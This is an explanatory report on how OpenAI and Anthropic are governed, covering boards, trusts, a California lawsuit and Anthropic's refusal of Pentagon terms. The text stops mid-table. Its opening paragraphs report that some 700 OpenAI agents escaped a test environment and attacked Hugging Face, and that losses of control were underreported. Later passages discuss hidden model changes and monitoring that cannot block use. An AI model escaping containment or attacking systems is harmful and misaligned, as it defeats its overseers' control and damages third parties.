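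Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a separate matter, a July incident in which about 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint accuses both the Foundation and the company of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

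The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and makes no separate claim that OpenAI broke its 2025 undertakings. Its introduction relies on OpenAI's public assurances and internal safety policies, and does not mention the mission-only rule. Bonta may have chosen the easier case. He can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing its statements with its conduct, but to show that it broke the rule he would need evidence of what the directors were thinking when they made their decisions.

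He could still enforce the undertakings. The memorandum remains in force unless both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where he filed this suit. Not For Private Gain listed the company as potentially breaking the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. It has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

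Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. Counting misled customers instead could produce a much larger sum. The court orders he wants matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office, however, complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

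### If OpenAI lists its shares

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It had not decided on the timing and warned that it "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's valuation at $852 billion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

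The Foundation should still be able to appoint the board after a listing. Its power lasts as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own directors can decide to give them up. New shareholders could pressure the company through the share price, but they could not elect directors who wanted a contract the board had refused. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contract would survive the offering.

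The government might also become a shareholder, in which case a board considering a Pentagon contract would have the customer among the company's owners. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. OpenAI's would be worth about $43 billion at the June valuation. The company has not clarified whether the shares would come from the Foundation.

The Foundation has a large financial interest in such decisions. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. If the company refused a government contract and its value fell by 20%, the Foundation would lose about $40 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases or its other causes. On a safety issue, the company's directors would have to disregard that loss. On other issues, the Foundation's directors could argue in good conscience that protecting the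 money serves the mission.

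## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing

Anthropic also gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), the right to elect most of its directors (four of seven). Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust would lose no money if the company turned down a contract, but the trustees cannot refuse a contract themselves. Until the listing in November 2026, a large enough majority of shareholders could take away the Trust's powers. At the listing, a new charter gave the founders most of the votes on general matters.

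### A shareholder that cannot profit

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into the documents for its Series A investment round in 2021. The Trust was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the final version.

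Anthropic justified the Trust by saying that it expected AI to have enormous effects on people who have no dealings with the company. Unlike customers, employees and suppliers, these people cannot bargain with it over terms. Public benefit status lets directors take the effects on the public into account, but shareholders still elect the directors. Anthropic wanted the Trust to make most directors also answer to someone other than the shareholders.

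Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, a form Delaware law allows, so its trustees must serve a stated purpose rather than particular people, as most trusts do. Its purpose matches the one in Anthropic's charter as a public benefit corporation, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which has almost no economic value. It held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one.

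The Trust has five seats. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and Anthropic says they are paid only for their time and service. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. Each trustee serves a one-year term, after which the others decide whether to reappoint them. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

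In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### Filling the seats

At first the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effect on society grows.

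Anthropic raised the money quickly. The Trust gained the right to a second board seat in July 2024 and a third that November, according to Stein-Perlman (2024) in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, had obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware.

The trustees took longer to use these rights. They had planned to elect their first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice of Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. When two trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) named only Kreps and Hastings as the Trust's appointments, although the Trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board more than a year earlier.

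By mid-May 2026 the board also included Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House deputy chief of staff, according to Palazzolo in The Information. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) inferred that the Trust had appointed him, since the other groups of shareholders had already filled their seats.

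The board had grown to seven by then, so the Trust's four directors were a majority, though apparently for no more than about four months. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders. The other shareholders' directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. If the board tied, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

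During those months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the Amodeis and Razavi on a government contract. The trustees could have changed that by filling the seat. They may have been waiting for a good candidate to become available, which is often sensible, but it was odd to go without a majority when a stock market listing was approaching.

### What the trustees could do about a contract

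If the trustees heard that Anthropic was about to sign a contract for lawful surveillance work that they thought was wrong, they would first want to read the contract. They have a broad right to request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect a customer's confidentiality, which a defense ministry would probably insist on.

The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the votes. The September 2026 charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model. Selling access to Claude through the cloud does not seem to require notice under either rule, so the trustees might not hear of an ordinary government contract until it is public.

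If the trustees found out about a planned government contract in time, they could advise the executives and directors not to go ahead. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected. The new directors could then instruct the chief executive to refuse the contract, or dismiss him if he signed it anyway. By then the government might already be using the model, and a dismissal could set off the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

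Anthropic never meant the Trust to intervene in most sales. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to interfere in day-to-day decisions or "our ordinary commercial strategy", and that the board would make the most important decisions. Its examples of the Trust's concerns were catastrophic risks from future models and the security of those models against nation-states. A contract with an army could be ordinary business or one of the important decisions. OpenAI's rule on safety and security is similarly ambiguous.

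According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the Trust can block important decisions, but the lawyers who drafted the Trust mention only a right to advance notice. The article may be referring to what the Trust could do through its directors, or to a power in a document that Anthropic has not published.

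The trustees are more involved in model releases. As of 2025, Anthropic sent them its reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and consulted them about changes to its safety policy. It is less clear who makes the final decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

The trustees can also make their views public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from them. If they thought a contract had betrayed the mission, they could say so there, or resign and explain why.

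### How shareholders could take the powers away

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". The company wanted to be able to correct mistakes without making the arrangement easy to undo. It expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the directors or the shareholders, but it included a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

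Under the charter that Stein-Perlman read in 2024, shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights with either a high percentage of all the votes or separate majorities among the founders and two groups of investors. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
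|---|---|---|
| *Either:* all voting stock together, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |
| *Or all of these:* founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

The charter also required the approval of 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to approve.

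These thresholds protected the Trust well against outside investors acting alone. Investors angry about a refused contract could use the first route only if the opponents held no more than 15% of the votes, and the second only with the support of holders of three quarters of the founders' stock. The Trust was less secure against founders and investors acting together, for example if both wanted a contract that the trustees opposed.

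A separate rule in some earlier charters limited what the Trust's directors could do with their majority. Certain decisions needed the approval of either the director chosen by investors or 61% of the board. The Trust's three directors made up only 60% of the five-member board, so they would have needed the vote of the investors' director or one of the Amodeis. The list of these decisions was in an unpublished agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether it included dismissing the chief executive. The September 2026 charter no longer contained the rule, though loops thought the investors' director probably still had some powers under the unpublished agreement.

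That charter appears to protect the Trust well. Loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares, which would end its special voting rights, required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The consent requirement may not have been new. In 2024 Stein-Perlman thought the older charter also kept the Class T stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it, but he could not reconcile that with the voting thresholds and suspected he had misread it.

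Loops concluded that any way for shareholders to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and called this a "kill switch". Without seeing the agreement, outsiders could not check how large a majority was needed or whether the directors also had to approve.

A second unpublished document, the voting agreement, could matter just as much. The charter implies that the Trust is a party to it, and loops pointed out that it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which would leave the trustees less choice than the charter suggests. Bilanz reported on October 22 that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*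 (Rijo, 2026).

### Is the Trust powerless?

Before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public had no good reason to trust the arrangement. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large that supermajority had to be. If Amazon and Google held many of the votes, a few profit-minded investors might easily reach it. They might never need to overrule the trustees, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid provoking them. He also thought Anthropic's secrecy was a bad sign, since he saw no way publishing the agreement would hurt the company unless its terms were weak.

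Some readers objected to the word "powerless". One argued that it would fit only if investors could easily stop the Trust from overriding their interests, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. This reader added that a power can exist despite legal and political limits, just as a US president has a veto that Congress can override.

Another reader replied that OpenAI's board had also had the formal power to dismiss Altman but was powerless in practice. The first reader did not accept that the board had been bound to fail, because prediction markets had often put the odds of Altman's quick return below 50%. But the odds may have been that low only because traders knew little about Microsoft's influence and the employees' loyalty.

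People also disagreed about why Anthropic kept the agreement secret. One reader suggested that the terms might be strong rather than weak, and that Anthropic didn't want investors to worry about a repeat of OpenAI's crisis. This seems less convincing for the largest investors, who had probably learned the terms before investing, but it could still explain why Anthropic didn't want a public argument about the terms.

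One of Stein-Perlman's concerns, that Anthropic and some shareholders could use their right to enforce the Trust to control the trustees, turned out to be fairly minor. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored its purpose, so someone else needs to be able to. The right probably matters only if the trustees break their own rules.

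The charter also addressed part of Stein-Perlman's main argument. It required more than a simple majority, and Amazon and Google turned out to hold no voting shares. He called the absence of anything bad in the charter "a small positive update", but he still wanted to see the trust agreement.

"Powerless" looks too strong for the period before the listing, when the Trust could choose most of the board and the charter made it difficult for investors to take that right away. His point about trustees avoiding a fight is harder to dismiss. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or openly opposed Anthropic's management. But its public record would look much the same whether the trustees agreed with management or were reluctant to challenge it.

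### Good governance or AI safety?

Nine people had served as trustees by October 2026:

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
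| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former head of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
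| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

After Christiano left, the Trust had only three members until Fontaine joined. It had three again from January to July 2026, and from August until Stubbs joined. One seat was still open after his appointment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports his conclusion. Anthropic told investors that the trustees were meant to have expertise in AI safety, as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise. But Christiano was the only trustee whose main job had been technical research on AI safety, and he left before the Trust had elected more than one director.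 (In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, apparently as the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general had required.) Most of the people the Trust put on Anthropic's board are experienced business executives, and none is an AI safety researcher.

This objection is serious for decisions about dangerous models. Trustees who could not judge a safety report would depend on the company's staff to explain it, and so would the directors they had chosen. The trustees could hire independent experts, since their agreement with Anthropic entitles them to reasonable resources, but there is no public evidence that they have a permanent staff.

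The objection is weaker for government contracts. To judge a surveillance clause, a trustee needs to understand law and intelligence work more than machine learning. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Cuéllar was a justice of California's supreme court, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. They could ask the Pentagon's negotiators good questions. But they might also be more sympathetic to military work than the employees who protest against it, so their expertise does not show which contracts they would want Anthropic to refuse.

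Cuéllar joined the Trust a month before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and left seven months later to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But the ban on holding equity protects trustees' independence only while they serve, and the published descriptions of the Trust mention no waiting period before a trustee can join the company.

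## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude in the fall of 2025, after American defense and intelligence agencies had been using the model for about a year. It had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and had signed the $200 million prototype agreement that July. Before making the request, the Pentagon had never described Anthropic as a security risk, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By early March 2026, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Lin has since struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

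### The two limits

Since March 2025 the agencies had used Claude Gov, a national security version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right, for itself and its contractors, to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

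Anthropic set the weapons limit because it thought Claude could not yet do such work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Its objection to surveillance was also partly technical, because the model might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei also argued that AI enables some kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the technical objections, but the legal one would remain until Congress acted.

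Amodei told Michael that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations, and offered to help it switch to another supplier if they could not agree.

### From ultimatum to ban

Both sides argued their case in public from January. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be put into AI contracts. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies.

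The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

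Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

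In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin gave examples of how far these orders reached. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor. Taken literally, Hegseth's order also covered Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic and sold services to the Pentagon.

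Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. His main argument was that the armed forces answer to an elected president and to the law, so a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law gains an "operational veto". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a milder version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But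 he thought the Pentagon faced too much uncertainty if a supplier it relied on for critical missions kept control over lawful uses.

Michael also had a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call.

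His third argument was that nobody can fully inspect an AI model. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a mission or train hidden biases into a new version. As evidence of the company's attitude, he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic gave the court news reports linking the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

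Finally, Michael complained that Anthropic was using the talks for publicity and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. It is a much weaker reason to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic that is unrelated to their Pentagon work, and government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

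The fear of a remote shutdown turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. That danger is real, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They said the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

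### Judge Lin's rulings

The two laws Hegseth used define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
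| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result so far | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

Lin heard the San Francisco case. On March 26 she granted a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on all its main claims except the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

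She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Nothing in its files showed that it had considered milder measures. Michael, who was running the negotiations, wrote the risk assessment himself, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

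Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Michael had tried to close a deal with the company the day after the designation. By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity.

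### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

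Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas was willing to assume Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

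On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to behave in a certain way. The lack of a remote off switch did not help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon has to install new versions eventually and cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Katsas shared Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this prospect "deeply sobering". He also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude.

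This interpretation is so broad that the Pentagon could probably apply it to any major developer, since they all train their models to decline some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a list beginning with "sabotage" and malicious functions is about deception and subversion, and she thought Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's legislative history suggests a narrower purpose.

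Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but did not think it had caused the designation. He thought the Pentagon excluded the company because it had refused an essential contract term. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive.

That disagreement matters to any board considering a refusal. If Katsas is right, the First Amendment does not help a company that the government excludes for rejecting its terms. If Lin is right, it protects a company that the government punishes for publicly explaining its refusal, so a company that refused quietly would have a weaker claim than Anthropic had, though it might anger officials less.

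On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

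Appeals in both cases could take years. While they are pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with civilian agencies and with companies that also supply the military.

### What the refusal cost

The July 2025 agreement could have paid Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The company told Lin that the full set of punishments would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and would cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual payment. Anthropic must have expected more revenue in 2026 than it said it could lose, so the agreement was worth less than 5% of that expected revenue.

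Most of the threatened loss would have come from customers who had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Some defense contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

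Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for help, and they assume that all the measures would take effect. Government lawyers pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic estimated it had actually lost billions of dollars in business, but the company has not publicly separated the effects of the surviving designation from those of the measures Lin blocked.

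It is unclear what happened to the original agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, but government lawyers argued in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

### Who at Anthropic decided

Amodei negotiated with Michael, met Hegseth and announced the refusal. Lin's account also names executives such as Sarah Heck, the head of policy, who attended the February 24 meeting. It does not mention Anthropic's board or the Trust.

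The directors may well have discussed the dispute, since the talks had gone on for months and the directors had two days between the ultimatum and Amodei's answer. But no published minutes show whether they voted or whether Amodei asked them to. A vote would have been wise, since a board meeting had helped protect Disney's directors and Anthropic faced a much more explicit threat.

The Trust was in a weak position to intervene. Two of its five seats were empty, and it apparently had only two directors on the board. If the trustees had wanted Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, their directors might not have had the votes to make him. There is no public sign that the trustees wanted that or took any action.

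Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence that a chief executive with firm views can turn down the Pentagon. It provides little evidence about whether the board or the Trust could have made a reluctant chief executive refuse, because nobody with power inside the company is known to have wanted to sign.

Anthropic's public benefit status may have helped a little. The company told Lin that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and its directors could rely on that reason without adding a commercial one.

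A board that agrees with a refusal may still want some say in how the chief executive handles it. On February 27 Amodei sent employees a memo that called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The Information published the memo within days. Michael then cited the memo in a declaration to the court, although it had played no part in the original designation.

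### What the investors did

Fortune (2026) reported on March 5 that Anthropic's investors were divided over the dispute. One investor, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their business, recalled Amodei's body twisting when he talked about the dangers of AI. This investor thought the limits made commercial sense because language models would never succeed unless people could trust them.

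Anthropic told Lin that some other investors had raised concerns like those of its customers. Some may have privately urged Amodei to compromise, which would be normal in a dispute of this size. But the evidence does not show that any investor demanded he accept the Pentagon's terms or threatened him if he did not.

Investors had few ways to force Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, and the other investors would have needed the founders' help to change the Trust's powers. No shareholder is known to have sued over the refusal, and one who did would probably have lost.

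A few investors joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which had criticized Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military. They described the interests of investors who care about a company's values, but their support does not show that they owned any Anthropic shares.

### What a board can see

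The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. The Pentagon was still using Claude, which reportedly ran inside Palantir's Maven system. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. He said that a human makes the final decision.

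Evidence from the lawsuit makes his answer plausible. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk score that Claude Gov gives each one, and the monitoring system cannot block anything. The two limits on weapons and surveillance were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

Anthropic's board cannot oversee uses of the company's model that its chief executive cannot see. The directors could have asked every sensible question about the Minab strike and still not learned whether the model had helped choose the target. If the Pentagon had broken either limit, they would probably have found out from a journalist or a whistleblower, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

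Anthropic's lack of access to its model also helped it win in Lin's court, because without access it could not sabotage the model during a mission. If Anthropic had negotiated for audits or live monitoring, it could have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits, but Michael would have had better grounds for saying that a supplier was interfering in operations. Under Katsas's broad definition, OpenAI's control over its cloud-based models might one day count against it.

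### Whether the customer or the shareholders mattered more

The government seems to have put much more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders did. Hegseth made a specific threat with a deadline and carried it out. Within a week the government had cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Over the same period, the published record of investor pressure consists only of some worried conversations and a magazine report that opinions differed.

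Anthropic refused despite the government's threat to punish it, but the threat may have decided what other companies did. Google signed its classified agreement in April, when it could see what had happened to Anthropic, and a company with weaker convictions or less money might have given in on February 27. Anthropic itself kept negotiating until at least March 4, which suggests that it took the consequences seriously.

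Pressure from investors is also hard to measure, because they can call a chief executive privately. Amodei had known for months that a refusal might be expensive, and he may have won over his main investors before the dispute became public. They had also invested in a company that advertised its caution, so they were more likely than most shareholders to accept a refusal.

The biggest reason for doubt is that Anthropic was still private. Its investors could not easily sell, and no daily share price showed how much the ban might cost them. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's announcement. If Anthropic had been listed, its shares would have been trading throughout, and the government's threats to its revenue would quickly have become losses for shareholders. It would then have been much harder to separate pressure from the government and pressure from investors.

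## Anthropic as a listed company: who can overrule whom

Anthropic was private when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, but the new shareholders have almost no say in whether it would refuse again. The charter that came with the listing gives seven co-founders just over half of the votes on general questions and lets the Trust elect four of the seven directors. If those four agree, they can outvote the founders' side of the board on a government contract. The founders can apparently overrule the Trust, but only with the employees' support.

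### What Anthropic sold

On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 24 million owned by existing shareholders. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy more, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares when the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, the shares sold for $93.5 billion in total, well above the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

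Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. After fees and $2 billion for the selling shareholders, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
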